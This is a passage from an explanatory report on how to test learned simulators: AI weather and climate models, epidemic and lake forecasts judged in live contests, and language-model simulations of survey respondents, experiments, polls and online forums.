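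FuXi trained on much the same archive and got the timing right, but it badly underestimated the rain, so having similar storms in the training data does not guarantee a good forecast. GraphCast did poorly on five storms of the same type from 2020 to 2023 that each brought more than 90 mm in 12 hours, near the top of the range for the whole hemisphere. Its success in Dubai suggests that it can forecast a familiar kind of storm in a new place, but does not show that it can forecast a storm near or beyond the global limit.

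AIFS also forecast the Dubai event up to eight days ahead, according to later work described in a review, *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026). ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast it fairly well, so the event shows that a learned model can match a physics-based one in such a case, but not that it does better.

### A warmer climate

Climate change is a harder problem because it changes conditions everywhere at once. *AIMIP Phase 1*, mentioned earlier, compared eight learned weather and climate models. They reproduced the historical climate well, though some showed too little warming. Their responses diverged in tests with the sea 2°C or 4°C warmer, so good results on the past did not show how a model would respond to future conditions.

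Translocation can help with some of this warming. If water at 15°C warms to 19°C, the archive already includes many places with water at 19°C. But the warmest parts of the open ocean are already at about 30°C. The same warming would bring them to 34°C, and the archive has very few records of the air above water that warm. So the tropics are a natural place to look first for disagreement between models.

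The organisers withheld carbon dioxide from the models' inputs because its concentration nearly identifies the year. It rose almost steadily over the training period, from about 337 parts per million in 1979 to about 397 in 2014. A network could therefore link carbon dioxide to anything else that changed over those years, including new satellites that altered the reanalysis. It would look accurate on the training years for the wrong reason, and given twice as much carbon dioxide, it might extend those accidental trends far into the future.

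Leaving carbon dioxide out of the inputs removes this shortcut, but the models then cannot forecast what would happen if its concentration changed while the sea stayed the same. Such a change would still have some effects, such as cooling the upper atmosphere.

When a learned model starts from conditions altered to represent a different climate, the effect of the change can fade even during a short forecast. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) studied the storm that led to the emergency at California's Oroville Dam in 2017. The researchers altered the storm's starting conditions to resemble a warmer future and a pre-industrial past, then compared several learned models with a physics-based one. In two related networks, almost all the difference between the future and present storms had disappeared after 24 hours. The difference may last longer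 in other models, and earlier work cited by Sun and colleagues found fairly robust short-range skill under climate change.

No observations exist for an ocean 4°C warmer, so researchers have to compare a learned model's response with those of physics-based models, which also have errors. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) argues that AI "shifts, rather than removes, the need for dynamical modeling". Dynamical models are the physics-based ones, which still supply training data and starting conditions. If a weather service stopped maintaining its physics-based model, it would lose much of its ability to check the learned one.

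### Tipping points

A gradual change can also push a system past a *tipping point*, where its behaviour changes in kind. May's insect population, which follows the rule x → ax(1−x), is a simple example. When the growth rate a is between 1 and 3, the population settles at 1 − 1/a. Suppose the growth rate rises slowly as the climate warms, and an ecologist trains a simulator on the years when it was between 2.5 and 2.9.

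| Growth rate a | Population after it settles | Share of a small disturbance left after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 2.7 | 0.63 | 70% |
| 2.9 | 0.66 | 90% |
| 3.2 | Alternates between 0.51 and 0.80 | Disturbances grow |

A simulator trained only on the settled populations would continue the trend in the second column and forecast a steady level of about 0.7 when a reaches 3.2. The population would actually alternate between a high level one year and a low level the next, and the settled levels give no sign of this.

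The last column gives a warning of the change: recovery from a disturbance gets slower, and extending that trend to 100% puts the change at exactly a = 3. A simulator that takes a as an input, and was trained on years when storms or disease disturbed the population, could therefore learn the value of a at which the population stops being steady. It would still need the right rule to forecast what the population does after that. Real records are shorter and noisier than this, and a sudden shock can push a system past a tipping point without recovery slowing first. Anyone who claims that a simulator can forecast a tipping point should show that it found one in a simulated system after training only on data from before the change.

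### Withholding the extreme, the region or the period

A tester can run the same kind of experiment on any learned simulator that its developer is able to retrain.

1. Decide what will be new in use. For a flood agency it may be a stronger storm, for a company entering a new country it may be the place, and for a planner it may be the climate. Withhold data of that kind.

2. Remove whole events. Deleting the rainfall at one gauge leaves the same storm in the winds, the pressure and the neighbouring gauges. Take out the complete maps, along with the days just before and after.

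3. Train a control version with the same amount of data missing at random, and train each version several times. Otherwise a poor result might come from the smaller archive or an unlucky training run.

4. Score the versions on every day of the test period, including those without an extreme, so that false alarms count. Then look separately at the withheld events, and plot the error against how far each one lies beyond the training data. Compare that curve with the full version's, since even a perfect average forecast will seem to get worse.

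5. Put part of the data back. If the simulator fails without any strong storms but succeeds when it trains on strong storms elsewhere, it can be trusted further in a new region than with a new extreme.

6. For conditions that nobody has observed, use a physics-based model as the test world. Train the simulator on that model's present climate, then compare it with the same model's warmer one.

A test result applies only to the task tested. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) presents StormGen, a learned generator of rainstorms. Its developers withheld 96 of the longest and most intense storm periods from training, including Hurricane Harvey, then generated 32 versions of each from its initial rainfall and a general setting for extreme storms. The generated storms went well beyond the limit of the training data. This is encouraging for an engineer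 who wants plausible floods for testing a drainage plan, but it does not show that StormGen could have warned Houston about Harvey, because the developers chose the extreme setting themselves.

A developer whose model fails can add simulated extremes from a physics-based model to the training data, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. The retrained model then needs to be tested on a new set of withheld events, because the developer decided to retrain it after seeing the results on the old ones.

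Many buyers cannot retrain a commercial simulator, but they can ask which events its developers withheld from training. They can also run it from altered starting conditions and check whether the change disappears from the forecast within a day or two. If the developers have never withheld any events, the simulator's track record covers only conditions like those in its training data, and users should keep a physics-based forecast or a wide safety margin for anything beyond them.

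## Testing simulators of epidemics and ecosystems

When conditions fall outside a learned weather model's training data, forecasters can compare the model with a physics-based one they trust. Epidemiologists and ecologists have less reliable equations and far fewer past cases to learn from. Their best evidence of how well a simulator forecasts comes from public contests in which teams submit forecasts before anyone knows the outcome.

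### Short records and an uncertain present

Shemetov and Weber (2025), in *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, list what made US flu and COVID-19 hospital admissions hard to forecast. The national data began in 2020, and they left out the first two seasons because the pandemic made those seasons so unusual, which effectively left two seasons to train on. They also list late and incomplete counts, and changes in vaccination rates, virus strains and people's movements. Because of these changes, an infection rate fitted to last winter's outbreak may be wrong this winter.

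Forecasting for 50 states does not provide 50 independent tests, because the states share much the same winter wave. Lemaitre and Lessler (2026), in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, report an average correlation of 0.83 between states' weekly flu admissions in two recent seasons. If forecast errors were as strongly correlated as that, 50 states would provide only as much evidence as

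50 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.83) ≈ 1.2

independent epidemics. Forecast errors are probably less correlated than admissions, but one good winter is still a small sample.

### The main kinds of epidemic model

A *compartment model* divides a population into groups and calculates how many people move between them. The standard version has the same three groups as the invented school: the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered (R), who can neither catch the disease nor pass it on. In a population of N people, each week brings

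new infections = β × S × I ÷ N

recoveries = γ × I

β is the infection rate and γ is the share of infected people who recover in a week. In the school, β = 1 and γ = 0.5. Infections rise while β × S ÷ N is greater than γ, which in the school means while more than 500 pupils are susceptible. The number of susceptible pupils falls from 569 in week three to 444 in week four, when the outbreak peaks. The model can therefore forecast a peak even if its data include no earlier one.

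Nobody observes S, the number of susceptible pupils. Suppose that by week two, 100 pupils have had flu without symptoms and recovered, but the nurse still counts them as susceptible. Even with the perfect rule, the forecast for week five is 272 infected, but the true number is 222.

*Statistical models* use patterns in the counts themselves, such as how this week's figure depends on the last few. They don't require an estimate of how many people are susceptible, but they can miss when a shortage of susceptible people starts to slow the epidemic. In the school's second week, infections have just grown by 31%. This table compares a "no change" forecast with a crude model that assumes the same growth will continue.

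| Weeks ahead | Infected in reality | Growth continues | "No change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 219 | 240 | 183 |
| 2 | 235 | 315 | 183 |
| 3 | 222 | 412 | 183 |

The growth model's forecasts are more accurate one week ahead but much less accurate after that. Real statistical models make more cautious forecasts, but live forecasts show the same weakness beyond the first week.

*Neural networks* can learn more complicated patterns if they have enough data. Developers can get more data by training a *foundation model* on large collections of records, sometimes from unrelated fields such as road traffic, before applying it to a disease. They can also build a *hybrid* that learns partly from simulated epidemics.

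### Results from the US forecast hubs

The CDC runs a flu forecasting contest called FluSight. Each week, teams forecast hospital admissions in every state for the current week, whose figures have not arrived yet, and for the next three weeks. They give ranges as well as a best guess. A similar contest covers COVID-19.

According to the CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, nine of the 28 models that submitted enough forecasts did worse than a baseline that predicts no change. Only one model did better than the CDC's ensemble, which takes the median of the teams' forecasts. Models generally beat the baseline by more in populous states such as Texas than in less populous ones such as Alaska, probably because small counts are noisier.

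*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) scored the CDC's ensemble over three seasons. These are the results for states and territories, measured by the weighted interval score, where lower is better.

| Season | Ensemble | "No change" | Outcomes inside the ensemble's 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 62 | 85 | 81% |
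| 2023–24 | 43 | 57 | 92% |
| 2024–25 | 75 | 125 | 91% |

The ensemble beat the baseline by at least a quarter every year, and its ranges were only slightly too narrow in the last two years. But a reliable range can still be very wide. The CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 5, 2025* (2025) gave a likely range of 7,300 to 33,000 national admissions for the week ending 22 March. That range helps a hospital judge whether admissions have peaked, but it is too wide to help it decide how many nurses to hire.

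### Why ensembles usually win

Nobody knows in advance which model will do best. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* tested 14 models on simulated outbreaks, 7 and 14 days ahead, and every model was the best at some point and the worst at another. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) also found that no type of model won consistently over ten real seasons, but the CDC's ensemble was near the top every year. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to forecast better.

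Combining models also cancels some of their errors. Suppose N models are unbiased and equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average, as a fraction of one model's error, is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N)

If 28 models have independent errors, their combined forecast has 19% of a single model's error. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2026) found an average correlation of about 0.6 among a sample of models that forecast COVID-19 cases. At that correlation, combining 28 models only reduces the error to 78% of a single model's, and adding more could not bring it below 77%. Another model of the same kind would therefore add almost nothing to the ensemble, but a less accurate one that uses different data might improve it.

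Results from COVID-19 fit this arithmetic fairly well. Dudley and Eisenberg report that in forecasts of deaths up to November 2021, the median model's error was 87% of the baseline's and the ensemble's was 66%, which is about three quarters of the median model's error. The best single model's error was 67% of the baseline's, so the ensemble mainly helped because users did not have to guess which model would be best.

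Frutos and colleagues tried six ways of giving more weight to models that had done well recently. In every season, at least one beat the plain median, but it was not always the same one, and a forecaster would have had to choose it beforehand. For national admissions in 2022–23, all three weighted averages did worse than a forecast of "no change", while the plain median did better than that forecast. One absurd forecast usually has little effect on a median. If five models forecast 100, 110, 120, 130 and 1,000 admissions, the median is 120 but the average is 292.

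### Influpaint's three live seasons

Lemaitre and Lessler's Influpaint is a diffusion model, like the weather model GenCast. It treats a flu season as a picture with one row per place and one column per week, where brightness represents hospital admissions. To make a forecast, it keeps the columns for past weeks and fills in the rest from random noise, much as photo software fills in a missing corner. Each forecast consists of 512 seasons completed this way. The model fills in all the remaining weeks together, without a week-by-week rollout.

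The developers had only 20 real seasons to train on, so they added 1,240 simulated ones and repeated the 20 until the real ones made up 30% of the training data. In retrospective tests, the model trained on this mixture had 8% less error than one trained on real seasons alone and 11% less than one trained on simulated seasons alone. Training on just the 20 real seasons therefore worked better than training on just the 1,240 simulated ones.

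Influpaint also competed live in FluSight.

| Season | Rank on average score | Outcomes inside its 50% range | Outcomes inside its 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 9th of 17 | 36% | – |
| 2023–24 | 24th of 27 | 29% | 72% |
| 2024–25 | 1st of 36 | 15% | 53% |

Influpaint's first place was on the average score, which depends most on large states and peak weeks, where the counts are highest. On a score relative to the baseline, it came 11th in 2024–25, with an error 29% lower than the baseline's. The year before, its error was 10% higher than the baseline's.

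Its ranges also got worse as its best guesses improved. In 2024–25, almost half the outcomes fell outside a range that should have contained 90% of them. If the errors followed a bell curve, the ranges would have needed to be 2.3 to 3.6 times as wide. A user who corrected them based on the previous season would have made them only 1.5 to 1.8 times as wide. The developers had changed the model between seasons, so the old record was a poor guide to the new version's calibration.

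Lemaitre and Lessler also ran the finished model on past seasons, using the final, revised counts. For 2023–24 it ranked 5th of 33, and 85% of outcomes fell inside its 90% range. This improved on the live result because both the model and the data were better, and only further live seasons can show how much of the improvement will last.

### Foundation models and programs written by AI

*Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (Jafari, Fox and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 kinds of learned model on about 20 years of flu records from ten US regions. The models forecast the share of doctors' visits that involved flu-like illness. The test was retrospective, but each forecast used only the version of the data available on its date. This table gives mean squared errors for some of the models.

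| Model | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA, a standard statistical model | 0.145 | 1.981 |
| Chronos, a general foundation model (best version) | 0.151 | 1.247 |
| LSTM, a neural network, as a rollout | 0.121 | 0.829 |
| LSTM, forecasting all four weeks directly | 0.145 | 0.735 |
| PatchTST, a neural network trained only on these records | 0.129 | 0.722 |
| PatchTST, trained first on flu hospital admissions | 0.124 | 0.678 |
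| MultiFoundationCore, a combination of several models | 0.118 | 0.627 |

Of the two LSTM rows, the rollout was more accurate one week ahead but less accurate by week four, because its errors built up. Training first on other data helped PatchTST most at four weeks, where it cut the error by 6%. Related data worked best on average, but a large collection of unrelated records did almost as well.

Chronos did poorly, but unlike most of its rivals it had no extra training on the flu records, so the result is little evidence of how well a foundation model could do after such training. Jafari and colleagues' own model did best. Their main comparison also leaves out a forecast that assumes no change, so it is hard to tell how useful any of these models would be to a health agency.

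AI can also write the forecasting program instead of making the forecast itself. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that does this. A language model rewrites a program, the system runs and scores the new version, and a search procedure chooses which version to rewrite next. For each forecast period in the 2024–25 COVID-19 season, the system selected a program by its score over the previous six weeks.

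The system could also reproduce other teams' methods. It wrote versions of eight models from short public descriptions, and six of them scored better than the originals. But these comparisons have the same flaw as its retrospective win over the CDC's ensemble, because the original teams had forecast without the later data revisions.

The live result is much stronger evidence. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, entered a revised system in the 2025–26 hubs for flu, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common lung infection. Its combination of many AI-written programs consistently matched or beat the CDC's ensembles, even for RSV, which had little past data. The CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists the system among that week's contributors.

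AI-written programs are now a serious choice for forecasts up to three weeks ahead. A second season of results would strengthen the case, because models' relative performance can change markedly over time, as Bracher and Funk note. Influpaint, for example, went from near the bottom to first place in one year.

### Peaks and new variants

Forecast hubs do worst when an epidemic is about to change direction, which is when forecasts matter most. In 2023–24, the CDC ensemble's 50% range missed both the rise in national flu admissions in November and the fall in January. The models' 95% ranges contained the smallest share of outcomes in the week of 30 December, when admissions peaked.

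In the live 2024–25 FluSight contest, a learned model made the same mistake as in the school example. Redman and Mullany (2026), in *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, fitted a rule to recent weeks of data and ran it forward. Their forecasts were good at the start and end of the season but far too high around the peak, which made them worse than the baseline overall. They then tried a version that finds similar past periods and follows what happened next. It reduced the overshoot, but so far only in retrospective tests.

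Influpaint represents a possible turning point more usefully. Early in a season, some of its 512 simulated futures keep rising while others turn down, so a planner can see that both are possible. The probabilities it gives the two outcomes still need checking, because its forecasts were overconfident in live use.

Variants that have not appeared yet are harder to forecast, because past case counts contain no information about them. The CDC handles this by modelling scenarios. For the winter of 2025–26, it modelled COVID-19 hospital admissions with and without a new variant that could partly escape immunity. The CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* found that both scenarios placed the peak within about a week of the actual peak but overestimated its size.

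The CDC's experts had expected a COVID-19 peak similar to or higher than the previous winter's. It was less than half as high, at 2.0 admissions per 100,000 people compared with 4.2. No such variant had become common, but the CDC also lists immunity from a large summer wave, milder disease and reduced testing as possible reasons. The experts' outlook for COVID-19, flu and RSV combined was correct, since the total came within 20% of the previous year's. Anyone who checked only that total would have missed the error on COVID-19.

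### 100,000 forecasts of seven lakes

Ecologists have a live contest too, run with data from the US National Ecological Observatory Network (NEON). In *What can we learn from 100,000 freshwater forecasts?*, Olsson, Carey and colleagues (2025) analysed forecasts for seven lakes in 2023, from 1 to 30 days ahead. Teams could submit a missed forecast late if they used only data available on the original date. The lakes had only three to seven years of past records, and five had no sensors in winter because of ice.

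The baseline forecast was the usual value for the date. For surface water temperature, 10 of 29 models (counting "no change" as a model) beat it on average. For dissolved oxygen, 6 of 15 beat it, but by at most 0.08 milligrams per litre.

For temperature, the most accurate model overall was a process-based one, which simulates how the lake works. It was the best model for the first 16 days and beat the usual value for the first 19. Most of the successful models lost their advantage between 15 and 25 days ahead. Nine of the ten used air temperature forecasts, so the limits of weather forecasting probably explain part of this decline.

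Three machine-learning models also beat the baseline. One of them, XGBoost, beat both the usual value and "no change" for all 30 days, and its 80% ranges contained 80.4% of outcomes. The other two did worse than "no change" for the first three days but were more competitive later. A lake manager might reasonably use the process-based model for forecasts up to two weeks ahead and XGBoost after that.

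The gains were largest at lakes where conditions differed most from past years, because the usual value was a poor forecast there. Olsson and colleagues left out forecasts of chlorophyll, the usual measure of algae, because of problems with the data. The contest's results therefore cover the water rather than the organisms living in it, and provide little evidence of how well anyone can forecast a population.

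### When the correct equations lose

Despite the process-based model's success, the right equations do not always give the best forecast. Petchey and colleagues cite a well-known example from 2013, in which Perretti and colleagues simulated populations with known equations and then fitted the parameters of those same equations to noisy records. Over short lead times, the fitted equations forecast less accurately than a "model-free" method based on analogues, which are similar moments in the record. *Interpretable, non-mechanistic forecasting using empirical dynamic modeling and interactive visualization* also warns that a well-tuned model-free method may beat the correct equations.

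May's insect population shows how this can happen. Suppose the true growth rate is 4, but an ecologist with the right equation estimates it at 3.9. The population is now 0.300, and it was 0.302 in an earlier year on record.

| Years ahead | True population | Correct equation, growth rate 3.9 | What followed the similar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.819 | 0.843 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.578 | 0.529 |
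| 3 | 0.994 | 0.951 | 0.997 |

Copying the earlier year gives a better forecast each time, although it involves no understanding of insects.

Hartig and Dormann objected that Perretti and colleagues had shown a failure of the fitting method, not of the equations. The example supports their objection, because a better estimate of the growth rate would remove the error. But an ecologist with 20 noisy annual counts may be unable to get a better estimate, so the result is still a useful warning about short records.

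The model-free method also depends on the future resembling the past. If a warmer climate changes the growth rate, a similar past year becomes a misleading guide, while the equation needs only a new value for that parameter. Petchey and colleagues mention this as the suggested advantage of process-based models, other things being equal. They also cite work on wild animal populations in which the latest count was the most accurate forecast. A simulator of a fishery or a herd should have to forecast better than the latest count does before anyone pays for it.

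### Lead times that the records support

| Quantity | Lead time with live support | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Flu admissions in US states | Up to three weeks, with an ensemble | Weak at the start and peak of a season |
| COVID-19 admissions and deaths | A few weeks, with an ensemble | New variants |
| RSV admissions | Up to three weeks, on one season's evidence | Little past data |
| Size of next winter's COVID-19 peak | None; treat projections as scenarios | Variants and immunity |
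| Surface temperature of lakes | About two weeks, and 30 days for one model | Seven lakes, one year |
| Oxygen in lakes | Small average gain over 30 days | Barely better than the usual value |

These limits apply to the places and methods tested. Redman and Mullany's model did worse than the baseline in the United States but came first in a Canadian contest, where only four models had enough forecasts to be compared. An agency in another country should therefore ask how a model scores against a "no change" forecast on the agency's own data, rather than rely on a ranking from elsewhere.

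Long-range forecasts of human populations are harder to check, because no one can score a forecast for 2050 until then. A demographer can test a learned model on past decades, but a country's records of births, deaths and migration cover only a few separate 25-year periods, and a war or a change in migration policy can make the next period unlike any of them.

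## Testing simulators of public opinion and social behaviour

Forecasts of public opinion can be checked quickly because new polls come out every week, but people disagree about what a poll measures. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) distinguishes predicting a number that will exist, such as a count of ballots, from measuring something vaguer, such as the share of voters who favour a candidate today. A simulator can be good at predicting such numbers and still be a poor substitute for the vaguer kind of measurement.

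Developers offer two tools for this work. A *simulated respondent* is a language model that answers as a particular person or type of person, one question at a time. A *simulated society* lets many such models read each other's messages and reply, and users treat the result as a forecast of how an opinion or a story will spread. Only the simulated society is a rollout, so its early errors can affect everything that follows. It is also much harder to check, and the evidence for it is weaker.

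### Simulated respondents built from interviews

The simplest way to simulate a survey respondent is to give a language model a demographic profile, such as a 45-year-old Republican woman from Ohio, and ask it to answer as that person would. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested whether giving the model more information about the person improves the simulation. They revised the study in November 2026 with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

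1. They recruited 1,052 US adults who matched the population on age, gender, race, region, education and party.
2. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life and views, using a fixed list of questions and its own follow-ups.
3. The same people answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a personality test. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments.
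4. The researchers put a person's interview, survey answers or both into the model's instructions and asked it to answer a new question as that person. They withheld the person's real answer and removed questions that largely repeated the interview.
5. Two weeks later, the participants answered again, to show how consistent people are with themselves.

| Method of predicting a person's survey answers | Correct |
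|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model with a demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The full simulation, the best of these, covers two thirds of the distance between the accuracy of giving everyone the most common answer and people's own consistency. The demographic profile covers only about 5%. This measure is more informative than dividing accuracy by consistency, which gives the full simulation 92% (72.8 divided by 79.5) and the demographic profile 76%, even though the profile barely beats giving everyone the same answer.

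The interviews helped with attitudes and personality but not with behaviour. In the economic games, where players decide how much to share or whether to trust a stranger, the full simulation's average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. The simulated players' choices were closer than real people's to those that earn the most money, a fault that researchers call hyper-rationality.

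Being right about individuals also doesn't guarantee a realistic population. Suppose 60% of a town supports a new tram. A simulator that answers "support" for every resident is right about 60% of them, but its poll shows 100% support. Park and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. When their simulations were based on demographic profiles, the answers varied only 70% as much as the real ones. Adding interviews and surveys raised that to 87%. The simulated people's attitudes were also too strongly correlated, so knowing someone's politics revealed more about their other views than it does in reality.

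Simulated copies of particular people are often called *digital twins*. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares twins with their originals in a series of preregistered tests, with methods fixed in advance, and describes five systematic distortions. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, also reports that twins do not yet replicate the views of the people they are modelled on. Park and colleagues show that better information about each person roughly halves most of the distortions they measured, but removes none of them. Park and two of those colleagues, Michael Bernstein and Percy Liang, have since founded Simile, which sells simulations of people, so tests by outsiders are especially valuable.

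### Predicting the results of experiments

Many users only need to know whether one message works better than another, not what the public thinks. In a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with 105,165 American participants. They asked GPT-4 to answer as people with various profiles who had seen one version of a message or another, and took the difference between the average answers as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results and were at least as good as those of human forecasters.

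A correlation shows whether the predicted effects are in the right order and proportion, but not whether they are the right size. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points, a model that forecasts 2, 4 and 6 has a perfect correlation but is wrong by a factor of two each time. The economist Steve Bickley, writing about the version of the paper that *Nature* published in July 2026, notes that GPT-4's estimates were also around twice as large as the real effects. Combining its predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

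The *Nature* version also reports that the correlations stayed high for studies that were not yet public when the model's training data ended, so it is unlikely that the model was mostly reproducing published results. The correlations were lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies, but still comparable to the combined forecasts of experts.

The right correction varies, so halving every forecast would not always work. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues ran, even the best-informed simulations overestimated effects by a median factor of 4.9. This is partly because their measure divides the effect by the spread of people's answers. If the simulated answers vary too little, the effect looks too large even when the change in the average is right.

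Errors of this size matter when researchers use a simulation to plan an experiment, because the number of participants they need is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, they need about 400 people in each group. If a simulation inflates the effect to 0.98, the same calculation gives 17 people in each group, and the experiment will probably miss the real effect.

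Predictions for experiments outside surveys are also encouraging. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 experiments from the economics literature, which measured what people did in everyday settings. Accuracy was lower on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. The model may have seen some of the results in training, because the experiments came from published work. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) reduces that risk by using trials published in 2026. According to Recht, the models predicted the outcomes of these trials surprisingly well.

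### Toothpaste that nobody bought

Market researchers have a similar use for simulated respondents. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys in which 9,300 people rated how likely they were to buy a personal care product, from 1 to 5. The study was by the consultancy PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive. Two language models then rated the same products by simulating consumers, each with a real participant's demographic profile.

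When the researchers asked for a number, the models nearly always gave 3, while most people had chosen 4 or 5. The researchers then asked the models for a short written answer instead. A separate program compared each answer with five reference statements, one for each rating, and gave more probability to the ratings whose statements were closest in meaning. In this table, a perfect match between simulated and real ratings scores 1. The last column shows how well each method ranked the products, as a share of the correlation between two halves of the human panels.

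| Method | Match to the spread of ratings | Ranking of products |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked for a number | 0.26 | 80% |
| GPT-4o, written answer | 0.88 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, written answer | 0.80 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, written answer, no demographic profile | 0.91 | 50% |

The last row shows that judging a simulation by how realistic its results look can be misleading. Without demographic profiles, Gemini matched the average human rating of 4.0 and came closest to the spread of human ratings, but it was by far the worst at ranking products. It rated almost every product highly, as people do, but made little use of the differences between them.

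The 90% is also less impressive than it sounds, because a simulator could correlate more strongly with one half of a panel than the other half does, since both halves contain sampling noise. Suppose the two halves have a correlation of 0.64. A simulator that knew each product's true average rating would have a correlation of √0.64 = 0.8 with either half, and would score 0.8/0.64 = 125%. One that scored 90% would have a correlation of only 0.72 with the true averages.

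Still, the simulated consumers did better than a conventional machine-learning model trained on half of the surveys, which scored 65%. But the researchers had adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these same 57 surveys, and they acknowledge that the statements might not work as well on others. The study shows that simulated consumers can approximate what people say they would buy, which is useful to a company that already relies on such surveys, but it provides no evidence about sales because the products were hypothetical.

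### Simulated polls and elections

Predicting the level of public opinion is harder than ranking messages or products, because errors shared by all the simulated people do not cancel. Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026) compared digital twins with high-quality polls in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* The twins estimated the public mood poorly, especially among Republicans and Black adults. They also exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal, as with the invented tram (*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, another part of the Pew report).

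The groups that models predict least accurately vary between studies. In the *Nature* study, the model was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. In the study by Park and colleagues, the gap in accuracy between political groups fell from 7.9 to 5.2 points when the model had survey and interview answers. Those groups also differ by 5.2 points in how consistent their own answers are. A user who cares about one group therefore needs a test on that group, with the same model and the same kind of question.

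Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* found that moving to GPT-5 and adding information about turnout and attitudes did not reliably improve accuracy. One estimate of attitudes to immigration was off by 11.3 points.

Elections give a firmer answer because officials count the votes. Semafor reported that Aaru, a company that polls simulated voters, had Kamala Harris narrowly ahead before the 2024 US presidential election, which Donald Trump won. Many conventional polls also had Harris ahead, and a single close election can't show which method is better.

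Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 races. The synthetic polls' typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. If the two methods were equally good and all their errors were independent, the synthetic polls would do this much worse by chance about one time in six. Verasight also sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The result is modest evidence against synthetic polls, and a campaign that can afford real polls has no reason yet to replace them with synthetic ones.

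### Building a simulated society

In a simulated society, the respondents also interact with each other. Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, built one to imitate the technology forum on Voat, a website similar to Reddit.

1. They measured ten 30-day samples of the real forum and used them to set how many users arrived and left, and how often they posted.
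2. They gave each simulated user, or *agent*, an age, an education, interests, one of four right-of-centre political leanings and a tendency towards toxic language.
3. At each turn, the software offers an agent two randomly chosen actions, such as commenting or sharing a link, or the option of doing nothing. A language model picks one and writes any text. The agent has no memory of its own and sees at most three earlier messages in a thread.
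4. The software adds the text to the forum and ranks posts by the reactions they receive, which affects what other agents see next.
5. This continues for 30 simulated days. The researchers ran the whole simulation 30 times and compared it with 30 real months.

MiroFish, an open-source prediction tool, works in a similar way. A user uploads documents about a situation, and the software creates agents from them, runs the agents on imitation social networks and writes a report on what is likely to happen.

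The forum study is more careful than most because it compares many runs with many real months. Its simulated average activity looks realistic, but the details are much less so.

| Average per month | Simulation | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 610 | 591 |
| New threads | 593 | 569 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Share of threads started by the most active 1% (median) | 5% | 30% |
| Share of users in the forum's central group | 20% | 5% |
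| Toxicity score of opening posts | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Toxicity score of comments | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The match in users and threads is weak evidence, since the researchers had set the arrival and posting rates using data from the same forum. The agents' topics also matched real ones almost perfectly, but the agents were sharing links taken from the real forum. The researchers had not set the results in the last four rows so directly, and there the simulation differed from the real forum. Activity was spread far more evenly among the simulated users than on the real forum, where a few people dominated. The simulated users also put too much hostility into opening posts and too little into replies. Someone who used this simulation to test a rule for moderating comments would therefore be testing it on conversations with hostility in the wrong places.

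The simulated months were also too alike. The published intervals imply that the number of users varied by about 30 from run to run, while the number in real months varied by about 170. Some of the real variation must come from the forum growing or shrinking over the years, which the simulation was not meant to cover. But anyone who treated the 30 runs as an ensemble would get a range far too narrow for a month chosen at random.

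### What a particular user would write

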